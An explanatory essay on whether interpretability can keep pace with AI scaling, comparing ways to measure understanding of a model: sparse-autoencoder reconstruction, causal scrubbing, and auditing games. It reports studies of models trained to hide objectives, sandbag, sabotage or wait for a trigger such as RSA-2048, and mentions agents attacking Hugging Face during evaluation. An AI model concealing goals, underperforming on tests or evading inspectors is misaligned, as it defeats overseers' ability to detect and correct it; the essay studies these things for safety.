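# Setting Interpretability Thresholds According to a Model's Capability

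## What it would mean for interpretability to keep pace with scaling

Interpretability is the attempt to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal computation, not only from its inputs and outputs. Some people who work on AI safety propose that developers train or release a more powerful model only if they understand its inner workings well enough. Applying this proposal requires a definition of "well enough", but there is no agreed definition.

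Most of the models in question are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, cut into short pieces, and gives a probability for each piece that might come next. A surrounding program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the function again. Billions of numbers, called parameters, determine what the function computes, and nobody chooses them by hand. Training starts with random parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to make slightly better predictions on an enormous body of text. Later training adjusts the same parameters so that the model follows instructions or completes programming tasks.

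Developers cannot read a model's computation from its code. The code is fairly short, and most of it is instructions for multiplying large tables of numbers. Whatever would explain why the model chose one word over another is in those numbers, which have no labels. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, contrasts this with ordinary software. He writes that a video-game character speaks a line because a person programmed it in, but when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose those words. He repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as grown more than built.

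Scaling means making models more capable by increasing the inputs to their training, above all computing power. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as these inputs grow, and they call the fitted curves scaling laws. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, makes the stronger claim that the laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with computing power, and that over a decade of evidence supports them. Other inputs matter too. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, by the blogger thezvi, lists seven things that Amodei thinks matter, including the quantity and quality of data and the length of training. A model can therefore become more capable without becoming larger, so its size is a poor measure of its capability.

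Developers find out what a model can do by running capability evaluations, such as exam questions, programming jobs or attempts to break into a practice network. The result may be a percentage or a task length, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do jobs that the model completes about half the time. A capability index is the one such number chosen to represent the model as a whole, and it always leaves some information out. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that models had advanced from the level of a smart high-school student to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work, and that they were further along in code than in other areas.

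### What researchers can see inside a model

Amodei uses "looking inside" to mean analysing the "soup of numbers and operations" that makes up a network, in a later essay excerpted in Lockwood's reading notes. Researchers note which parts of the network respond to which inputs, or alter a part and watch how the behaviour changes, much as neuroscientists do with animal brains.

A few of a network's individual units, called neurons, respond to one recognisable thing. Most respond to a mixture of unrelated words and concepts, because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition, and it leads them to look for features rather than interpret single neurons. A feature is a particular combination of many neurons, represented as a direction in the model's internal activity, that appears to stand for one concept.

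The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that takes the list of numbers a model produces at some point in its computation, rewrites it as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original. Training penalises both poor rebuilding and using many entries at once. As a result, the entries tend to correspond to single concepts, some of them surprisingly specific. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and one for genres of music that express discontent. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic's staff amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is decent evidence that the feature helps produce the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

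Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei says that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If the total is one billion, researchers had found about 3 per cent of them. That percentage is a crude example of coverage, the share of a model's computation that an explanation accounts for by some stated measure. The uncovered remainder is the amount left unexplained, here about 970 million concepts.

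I would not lean on the 3 per cent.

The fraction of a model's concepts that have been found depends on a guess at the total, and it doesn't measure how much of the model's computation is understood. A list of features is more like a parts list than an explanation of how the model works. To explain that, researchers trace circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another in steps. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. At the time of the essay, Anthropic had found a small number of circuits by hand and expected there to be millions.

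### The race in Amodei's essay

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that AI in general was "further ahead than our efforts at interpretability" and moving fast, and later that "we are thus in a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He did not use the words "keep pace", but he wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

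Amodei said he would bet that within five to ten years, which means 2030 at the earliest, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. Yet he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it does, it will come about three years or more before interpretability is ready. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but that lead would not close the gap by itself if AI arrives that early.

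Other researchers doubt that interpretability can reliably detect deception at all. The case for relying on it is that a sophisticated deceptive AI could imitate good behaviour perfectly, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reply that cites Amodei's essay, says its author once accepted this argument but no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. If that is right, a threshold set at high reliability may be impossible for any powerful model to pass.

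By September 2026, Amodei was calling on developers to slow the improvement of capabilities so that risk prevention had time to keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He worried that AI's growing role in building its successors could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he still thought that people understood only a tiny fraction of a model's inner workings. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to use the extra time for interpretability, better-run operations, alignment with human values, and more testing.

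### Why "keep pace" is not yet a rule

A rule has to give a yes or no for any given model. Suppose an old model has one billion features, of which researchers have identified 30 million, and its successor has ten billion, of which they have identified 300 million. The number of identified features has grown tenfold, coverage has stayed at 3 per cent, and the number of unidentified features has grown from 970 million to 9.7 billion. Whether interpretability has gained, stood still or lost ground depends on which of these measures the rule uses.

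How much capability has grown also depends on how it is measured. Suppose an old model could finish tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and a new one can finish tasks that take eight. Measured by task length, capability has grown eightfold. On some benchmark, the same two models might score 60 and 75 per cent, an increase of a quarter. An interpretability programme that doubled its results would be far behind capability growth measured by task length, but comfortably ahead of growth measured by the benchmark.

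Commentators raised a version of this problem against Amodei's 2026 proposal. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, and a columnist in The New Indian Express objects in *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* that a speed limit on AI's self-improvement needs "a speedometer nobody has built". Both were discussing the pace of a whole field, which is harder to measure than one model's score on one test. But a rule that depends on capability still needs someone to choose the test.

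Even if everyone agreed on how to measure interpretability and capability, they would still need to decide how the two should relate. Amodei describes a race with an end point, in which interpretability should mature before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Keeping pace would instead require interpretability to keep up for as long as models improve. Amodei also wrote that the matter is not all-or-nothing and that every advance helps. That seems true, but it leaves open how poorly a developer must understand a model before it should stop.

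Models may not get steadily harder to understand as they improve. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger's account of what Olah believed while at OpenAI, describes very simple models as easy to interpret and somewhat stronger ones as messy, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need. Olah expected concepts to become crisper again up to about human level, and alien beyond it. He based this hypothesis partly on image-recognition networks much weaker than current models.

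The 2027 goal is closer to a rule than the race is, because it specifies a result, finding most problems. The natural measure is the miss rate, the share of a model's real problems that an inspection fails to find. Taken literally, "most" allows a miss rate of just under one half. Calculating the rate requires knowing how many problems there were, so researchers use auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. Anthropic ran such a trial before the essay, and Amodei reports that several teams found the flaw, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. Researchers could therefore measure a miss rate for planted flaws, but it may not carry over to flaws that nobody planted.

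Amodei did not propose his goal as a legal standard. In 2025 he thought it was too early to require such inspections because it was unclear what a law should ask companies to do, and he preferred that they disclose their practices. The testing regime he proposed in June 2026 would apply above a threshold of computing power and cover four kinds of risk, but it would not require any level of understanding. In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it, but none of the five headings in his outline for legislation names a standard for that.

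### Three designs in outline

Some notation helps in comparing the alternatives. M is the model under review, whose further training or release depends on the test. U(M) is measured understanding, a score from a stated procedure that measures how well people can explain M. C(M) is measured capability, M's score on the chosen capability index. T is the threshold.

- A fixed threshold requires U(M) ≥ T, with the same T for every model.
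- A capability-indexed threshold requires U(M) ≥ T(C(M)), where T rises with C(M), as in Hubinger's proposal of stricter understanding for more capable models.
- A predecessor comparison requires U(new) ≥ k × U(old), where k is a number set in advance and k = 1 means that developers must understand the new model at least as well as the old one.

U is a placeholder in all of these for a quantity such as coverage or the share of planted flaws that inspectors find. If the quantity should be small, like the miss rate or the uncovered remainder, the inequality reverses and T becomes a ceiling.

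### The decisions a test could govern

Developers make at least four decisions that a test could delay: to start a training run, to continue it, to use the resulting model inside the company, and to release it to the public.

At the start of a training run, M does not exist yet, so a test has to measure an earlier model or a small trial version and treat the result as a forecast. Developers sometimes delay this stage for safety reasons. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January, citing the security of the model's parameters and the quality of its alignment.

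During a training run, researchers can inspect saved copies of the partly trained model and compare one with the next. However, Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden exam, which is informative only while training does not aim at it. Training a model directly on the results would destroy their independence, and even consulting them too often within one run to decide what to change gradually weakens it.

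Internal use begins when a company puts a new model to work on its own code and research. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, with exemptions for alignment, security and safety work. A test that governed only public release would not cover internal use. Harm can happen during this period, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them.

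An inspection fits most easily before public release, when the model is finished and the developer can still withhold it. In Hubinger's account of Olah's views, the developer uses every interpretability tool on the model before deployment and, if they find something dangerous, discards the model and tries again. Hubinger adds the condition that the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

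Somebody also has to do the measuring for each of these decisions. The complaint in Tech Trenches about Anthropic's delay is that nobody outside the company saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work counts as ready. A published threshold would replace "ready" with a number, but outsiders could rely on the number only if someone other than the developer had measured U(M) or checked the measurement.

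## Ways to measure how well a model is understood

Each of these designs needs a definition of U(M), the measured understanding of the model under review. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Hubinger set two requirements for such a measure. It should not depend on one method of understanding models, because methods will change and people will accept a standard more readily if it doesn't prescribe one. A passing score should also show enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. He called finding such a measure an open problem and was not sure anyone had yet understood any model that well.

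Researchers already compute several numbers that might indicate how well a model is understood. Some measure how accurately a description of the model's internal activity can reconstruct that activity, some measure how well an explanation holds up in experiments, and some count how many deliberately planted flaws inspectors find.

### Rebuilding the model's activity

One could measure understanding by how closely a sparse autoencoder's copy of a model's internal activity matches the original. Let x be the list of numbers that the model produces at some layer, x̂ the rebuilt list, and x̄ the average list over many inputs. Then:

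fraction of variance unexplained = average of |x − x̂|² ÷ average of |x − x̄|²

One minus this fraction is the variance explained. Always guessing the average would score zero. At 90 per cent, the squared error is a tenth of what that guess would produce. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used this kind of error to evaluate autoencoders at OpenAI. The largest had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations.

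A developer can raise the score without learning anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible pattern of activity a feature of its own. It would rebuild everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, and it would reveal no structure at all, like a dictionary with a separate entry for every sentence anyone might utter. Allowing very many features to be active at once also makes copying trivial. A rule would therefore have to fix both the number of features and the number active at once, and nobody knows the right values for a given model. (Larger models need more features to reach the same score.)

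Even a count of features can be misleading, because many of them may be inactive. Gao and colleagues note that an earlier autoencoder with 34 million features, probably the source of Amodei's "over 30 million", had only 12 million live ones. The rest had not activated in ten million pieces of text. If the model has a billion concepts, which is a guess, counting only the live features would lower coverage from about 3 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

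Variance is also a poor guide to importance, since a direction that varies little may still matter a great deal to what the model does next. Researchers therefore substitute x̂ for x while the model is running and measure how much worse it predicts text. The loss is the average prediction error, so lower is better. Write L for the normal loss, L_rebuilt for the loss after the substitution, and L_zero for the loss when researchers set all the numbers in x to zero:

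loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rebuilt) ÷ (L_zero − L)

A score of 90 per cent means that the substitution does a tenth of the damage that deletion does. But deletion at that point damages the model so badly that a tenth of the damage can still be large. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, deletion raises it to 12.0, and substitution raises it to 2.18. The score is 9.82 ÷ 10, or 98.2 per cent, although a loss increase of 0.18 would be a serious setback for a language model.

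The largest autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2 per cent. Gao and colleagues distrusted this number for the reason just given, and instead estimated how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts only as well as GPT-4 does with the substitution in place. They found it would take 10 per cent of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4.

So the same autoencoder, at the same layer of GPT-4, scores 98.2 or 10 per cent depending on the formula. GPT-4 would pass a 90 per cent threshold under one formula and fail it badly under the other.

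The compute measure is the more informative of the two. A score of 90 per cent would mean that the model, with the rebuilt activity in place, predicts text as well as one trained with nine-tenths of the computing power. A score of 10 per cent means that the reconstruction loses roughly what the last tenfold increase in training compute added. This is a problem for safety tests, which are usually run because of the newest capabilities. The dictionary of whole sentences would get full marks on this measure too. All these scores also describe only a single layer, in this case five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, rather than the whole model.

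Computing these numbers doesn't require knowing what any feature represents. Labelling features introduces its own errors. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated scoring method rated the label "stop" highly, because the method mostly rewarded labels for covering the cases where the feature activates and barely penalised them for covering others.

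#### Descriptions in words

A natural language autoencoder appears to avoid this problem because its explanations must be in ordinary language. One network describes the activity in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that training rewards the first network for descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding. A high score for accuracy therefore looks like evidence that the description is true.

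A good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the claims in a description are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that compared true descriptions with fluent versions in which one claim was false. A network that rebuilds activations from descriptions picked the right activation out of 40 candidates 95.0 per cent of the time from the true descriptions and 94.9 per cent from the false ones (chance is 2.5 per cent). Falsifying a claim increased the error of the rebuilt activation by 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for swapping in the description of a different activation. A good score therefore shows that a description identifies the right activation, but not that any particular claim in it is correct. The false claim could be one an inspector needs, such as "the model believes the user's story".

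Training longer to raise the score may not help either. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used tests that resemble an auditor's work, such as telling whether a hint had misled a model or catching a silent fabrication. Performance on every test rose early in training, but extended training lowered it on some.

### Testing an explanation by experiment

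Researchers can also test an explanation by interfering with the model. The most fully developed example is causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in *Causal Scrubbing* in 2022. The researcher draws the explanation as a diagram of steps and states which part of the network carries out each one. A program then swaps the network's activity between different inputs wherever the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right.

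Redwood illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks the second in the same way, and part D checks whether either condition holds. The third number and part C play no role. Now feed in 5, 6, 7. If A only registers whether the first number exceeds 3, its activity on the input 8, 0, 4 should do just as well, so the program substitutes it. C's activity can come from any input whatever. The program works backwards from the output and makes all the permitted swaps together, each with a randomly chosen input. Then it measures the loss of the scrubbed network:

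performance recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) ÷ (L_random − L)

L_random is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled among the questions. Redwood tried the method on a small network that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. Of three claims about how the network works, the first and second together recovered 88 per cent, the first and third recovered 84 per cent, and all three recovered 72 per cent. A more specific explanation allows more swaps, so it has more chances to be wrong.

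The team also tested explanations of induction, a two-layer language model's tendency to predict B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. A simple explanation recovered 35 per cent. This rose to 86 per cent when the researchers included more routes by which information could travel.

A score of 90 per cent would mean that the network keeps nine-tenths of its advantage over shuffled answers, on that task and that data, after the program scrambles everything the researcher called irrelevant. In a comment a few months later, one of the method's developers regretted having thought he could interpret the percentages: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He could not tell whether explanations with such scores were good enough for safety work or so incomplete as to be basically useless. He preferred to judge an explanation by what people could do with it, such as constructing inputs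 that make the model fail. According to a later comment, these disappointing scores led the team to abandon interpretability research.

#### The explanation that always passes

Hubinger objects that causal scrubbing tests whether an explanation is sufficient but not whether all of it is necessary. The score can fall if a researcher calls something irrelevant when it matters, but there is no penalty for calling everything relevant. For example, the explanation "the whole model matters for every behaviour" allows no swap that could change anything, so the scrubbed network is the same as the original. L_scrubbed therefore equals L, and the explanation scores 100 per cent even though it contains no information.

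In a reply under Hubinger's post, a commenter described Redwood's experiments with a penalty for large explanations. Size here means the number of dimensions of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, that the explanation treats as relevant. In its simplest form, the corrected score would be:

score = performance recovered − λ × size

Somebody has to choose λ, the penalty on an explanation's size, measured as a share of the model. Suppose one explanation is the whole model and another uses a tenth of the model and recovers 86 per cent. With λ at 0.5, the whole-model explanation scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the smaller one scores 0.86 − 0.05 = 0.81. With λ at 0.1, they score 0.90 and 0.85, so the whole-model explanation again scores higher, even though it is empty. A regulator could publish recovery and size separately, but then it would need two thresholds.

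Redwood's experiments also added an adversary to discourage explanations that leave things out. It looks for omitted parts of the model and tries to change the scrubbed model's predictions by putting them back. This complements the penalty, which discourages padding. The commenter did not claim that these measures answer every concern.

Published circuits can also contain unnecessary connections. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six published circuits, including for whether each was minimal. For two of them, removing a fifth of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

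Redwood lists other ways in which a wrong explanation can pass. If two properties always occur together in the test data, the method cannot distinguish between them. For example, if every dishonest answer in the data is also long, a researcher could mistake a dishonesty detector for a length detector without getting a lower score. Parts of a network may also exist to suppress a rule of thumb when it doesn't apply, and an explanation that ignores them can look better than it should on data where the rule works.

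Causal scrubbing also fails Hubinger's first requirement, because it accepts only explanations in the form of a computational diagram. The reconstruction scores fail it too, because they require an autoencoder, and a developer might understand a model by another method.

### Counting planted flaws

Auditing games do better on that requirement. Inspectors may use whatever methods they like, and what counts is whether they find the flaw. The measure is:

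detection rate = planted flaws found ÷ planted flaws

The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic game in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams found the objective without knowing it beforehand. This was encouraging, but all four teams examined the same flaw in the same model, so three-quarters is not a detection rate across flaws. Even if the teams count as four independent trials, a 95 per cent confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent.

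People cannot play again once they know the answer, so later games often use AI agents as inspectors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found seven of ten implanted behaviours.

AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with downloadable parameters. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. They made four models for each behaviour, planting it through training on either documents that describe it or chats that display it, and then using one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten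 guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a second AI model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as raw text outside the chat format. Tools that look inside the model did worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any class of model, although in one case they raised success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered success to 22.3 per cent, partly because the models then falsely confessed to misconduct, which misled the agent.

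That result is a problem for anyone who wants an interpretability threshold. If U(M) is the detection rate, a developer can earn its best score without interpretability. Hubinger's first requirement allows this, because it accepts understanding gained by any method. But he also worries that a capable model could deceive whoever is testing its behaviour, in which case high scores from conversation would be the least trustworthy. AuditBench gives some support to this worry. Averaged over tools, success fell from 51.3 per cent on the easiest class of models to 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from chats and then been given the stronger training against confessing.

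#### What a detection rate leaves out

A success rate of 90 per cent on AuditBench would mean that in nine runs out of ten, one guess in a list of ten was right. The nine wrong guesses don't lower the score. In a simpler test, where inspectors only say whether a model is flawed, they could reach a miss rate of zero by calling every model flawed.

False alarms are common. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor that had to describe a model's hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. When the auditor was given an unmodified Llama model's answers to direct questions, it correctly concluded "none" in only 8 per cent of trials. It usually described a nonexistent goal of maximising user engagement. Prompting the Llama model in other ways raised the figure to about half. If one model in ten is flawed, an inspection that catches 90 per cent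 of flawed models but also condemns half of the sound ones would flag 9 flawed models and 45 sound ones out of every 100, and developers would soon stop taking it seriously.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute gave a team of inspectors five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they hid their abilities during tests. The other three were harmless, so the game also tested for false alarms. The inspectors classified only one model correctly, because they flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbagging ones. When allowed to train the models further, they classified two correctly, fewer than coin tosses would get on average. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate a detection rate from so few models and a single team of inspectors.

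Anthropic had more success with models that had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones.

A model can also fail to show a flaw that was planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. Seven passed the screening, which required a model to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model used for comparison. When a model hardly exhibits a behaviour, inspectors' failure to find it is weak evidence about their ability.

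Tools that help find planted flaws may not help explain flaws that arise on their own. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from ordinary conversations and found their causes by editing the prompts. Google's Gemma, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked an AI predictor which edits would change a behaviour, with and without tools that read the model's internal activity. The tools were sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, and models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. All three kinds had helped auditors find planted flaws, but none improved the predictions over reading the conversation alone.

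Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A planted flaw tends to show up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an inspector can search for whatever looks out of place. An ordinary behaviour is caused by something in the prompt, and the tools' outputs almost always mention both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The natural language autoencoder's output stated an explicit cause for 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. The experiment excluded tools that alter the model's activity, because altering it comes close to running the test itself, so those tools might do better. But on this evidence, a detection rate for planted flaws probably overstates what the same tools would find in an ordinary model.

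#### A score for the tools or for the model

Hubinger's own objection to auditing games is that they test interpretability tools without measuring how well anyone understands a particular model. Suppose a set of tools finds 90 of 100 flaws planted in various Llama models. A developer then applies the tools to model M, finds nothing, and reports a score of 90 per cent, though that figure comes from the Llama models. If M has a flaw like the planted ones and is equally easy to inspect, the tools have about a one in ten chance of missing it. If M hides its flaw better, or the flaw is of a new kind, the 90 per cent figure doesn't apply. Every later model would also get the same score until somebody ran the game again.

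One fix would be to plant the flaws in copies of M and repeat the game for each new model. The result would then depend on M, but this approach would require considerably more resources, and planted flaws would still differ from natural ones. Hubinger thinks the games could be part of a test of understanding, to check whether a tool is robust.

### Averages and rare mechanisms

Most of these measures are averages. Let s(x) be a score from 0 to 1 for how well an explanation accounts for what the model does on input x. An average-case measure is the mean of s(x) over a set of inputs, usually ordinary text or typical requests. A worst-case measure is the lowest s(x) over all inputs the model could receive.

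Suppose a model contains a mechanism that activates on one input in a million and then does something dangerous. An explanation that is completely wrong about this mechanism but perfect on all other inputs would have an average score of 99.9999 per cent. A threshold of 90 per cent would allow 100,000 such mechanisms if each activated on different inputs. Testers would need about three million random inputs for a 95 per cent chance of activating the mechanism at least once. In a service that answers a billion requests, it would activate about a thousand times.

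Those figures assume that the requests resemble the test inputs. A model deliberately waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would be harder still to catch by testing, because it could wait for something that the testers cannot produce. In the standard example, the model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has been able to factorise.

Hubinger wants a measure based on worst-case guarantees that isn't tied to a narrow set of inputs. Without that, he argues, a test of understanding has much the same weakness as the behavioural tests it was supposed to improve on. Causal scrubbing always needs a set of inputs to swap between. He suggests using all the training data, which would help, but the result would still be an average.

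An auditing game's overall score is an average across different flaws as well as runs. Using ordinary chat, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent identified the flaw in 60 of 64 runs on models that withhold information to protect animals, but in only 17 of 64 on models that defer to mistaken users. Its overall rate was 35.5 per cent, which differs from its rate for either flaw. Nobody knows in advance which kind of flaw M has, so a cautious regulator would set the threshold on the kind that inspectors find least often.

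Nobody can calculate the true worst case for a large model, because there are too many possible inputs. People or programs can search for bad cases, as the adversary in Redwood's experiments does. The worst case they find may be less bad than the true one, so the score can be too optimistic, by an amount that depends on the quality of the search.

Hubinger also suggested two measures that don't prescribe a method. The first is whether a developer can remove a particular failure purely by deleting training data, which would require knowing what the model learned from each example. He conceded that retraining a large model for this would be too expensive. Under the second, developers would have to explain every failure after it happened, and their score would be the share of known failures they explained. He thought this might work if AI advances slowly enough for the early failures to be survivable.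 He also considered measuring how well developers can predict a model's outputs, but doubted that this would carry over to the cases that matter.

Bad explanations of a failure are easy to produce after the fact, though. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. A developer could pass the test by guessing well, unless the test also checked each explanation by experiment.

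The table compares the measures on three points that matter for a threshold. A meaningful zero is a score that corresponds to knowing nothing.

| Measure | Comparable across models of different size? | Meaningful zero? | Bears on danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | Only with agreed rules for the number of features and how many may be active | Yes: always guessing the average activity | No: weights activity by how much it varies |
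| Loss recovered | Poorly: the damage from deletion differs between models | Hardly: zero means a wrecked model | Only through average prediction of text |
| Equivalent training compute | Partly: needs a curve of loss against compute for each family of models | Yes: no better than an untrained model | Indirectly: registers lost capability of any kind |
| Causal scrubbing | Only for the same task and data, with a limit on the size of the explanation | Yes: no better than shuffled answers | If the task tested is itself dangerous |
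| Detection rate in auditing games | Yes, if researchers plant the same flaws in copies of each model | Only alongside the false-alarm rate | Yes, for flaws like the planted ones |
| Worst case found by search | Only if the search is equally thorough for each model | Depends on the score it is applied to | Yes, as far as the search reaches |
| Share of past failures explained | No: each model has its own failures | Yes, once guesses are discounted | Yes, for failures that have already happened |

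## How coverage changes as models grow

People who describe interpretability as racing against scaling assume that larger models are harder to cover. They might be, for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy. A larger model may contain more features, which would require a bigger sparse autoencoder. The extra features may stand for rarer concepts, which would require more text to train the autoencoder on. The features may also interact in more complicated ways, which would require more work on circuits.

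### More features

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, allowing 32 active features at a time. The larger the model, the more features an autoencoder needed to reach a given reconstruction error. Adding features also reduced the error more slowly in larger models.

If the error is proportional to n^−b, where n is the number of features, halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as many features. A small change in b therefore makes a big difference, since the multiple is 32 if b is 0.20 and 76 if b is 0.16.

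For GPT-4 itself, the researchers fitted a formula in which k is the number of features active at once and ln is the natural logarithm:

variance unexplained = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With k = 32, this becomes:

variance unexplained = 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.199

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second is a floor that no number of features can lower. The formula gives these values for the variance explained:

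| Number of features | 32 active at once | 128 active at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 64% | 72% |
| 16 million | 70% | 77% |
| 1 billion | 75% | 80% |
| No limit | 80% | 82% |

The row for a billion features goes far beyond anything OpenAI trained. The formula also describes autoencoders trained until they stop improving, and OpenAI didn't have enough computing power to do that with 16 million features. As a rough guide, though, the formula implies that at 32 active features, halving the part of the error that can shrink takes about 71 times as many features. Gao and colleagues found that the amount of text needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65. If the computation for each piece of text grows in proportion to n, training with 71 times as many features would take about 1,100 times as much computing power. The researchers expect the text requirement to grow faster eventually,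 because otherwise each feature would have almost nothing to learn from.

The researchers had not expected the floor. They suggest that some of the activity may be unstructured noise, which an inspector could leave uncovered without losing anything. Alternatively, the activity may contain structure that sparse autoencoders cannot represent. In that case, a developer could not meet a requirement of 90 per cent of variance explained at either setting in the table, however much it spent.

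*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines this leftover error in Google's Gemma 9B. It splits the unexplained variance into three parts: absent features, which the autoencoder has not learned; linear error, which a fixed linear formula can predict from the original activity; and nonlinear error, which it cannot. Adding features to the autoencoder directly addresses only the absent features. The researchers reduced the nonlinear error by using autoencoders trained on earlier parts of the model.

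They also found that the size of a large autoencoder's error on a piece of text can be predicted from a small autoencoder's error on the same piece. Enlarging an autoencoder therefore tends to leave the same passages worst covered, so an inspector could use a small autoencoder to find the passages where a large one will do badly. But the experiment varied the size of the autoencoder, not the model, so it doesn't show whether larger models leave more error of any kind.

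The comparison across GPT-4's relatives is the best evidence here that larger models need more features, but it used the same limit of 32 active features for every model. If larger models represent more concepts at once, that limit becomes more restrictive as models grow and causes some of the extra difficulty. A fairer test might raise the limit with model size, though researchers would have to choose how quickly to raise it.

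GPT-4's score of 10 per cent on the compute measure came from one autoencoder on one model, so it doesn't show whether the shortfall grows with model size. There is some informal evidence that it might. Gao and colleagues thought most features from GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, looked interpretable even on randomly chosen examples, but many of the activations they sampled from GPT-4's features did not yet clearly correspond to one thing.

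### Rarer features

Features for rare concepts are harder to find than features for common ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, but even the largest had gaps. Claude could list all the London boroughs when asked, yet the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

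"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined what determines whether a concept has a feature, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). It counted how often each concept's name occurred in a sample of text and checked whether any feature specifically represented the concept. Frequently mentioned elements nearly always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

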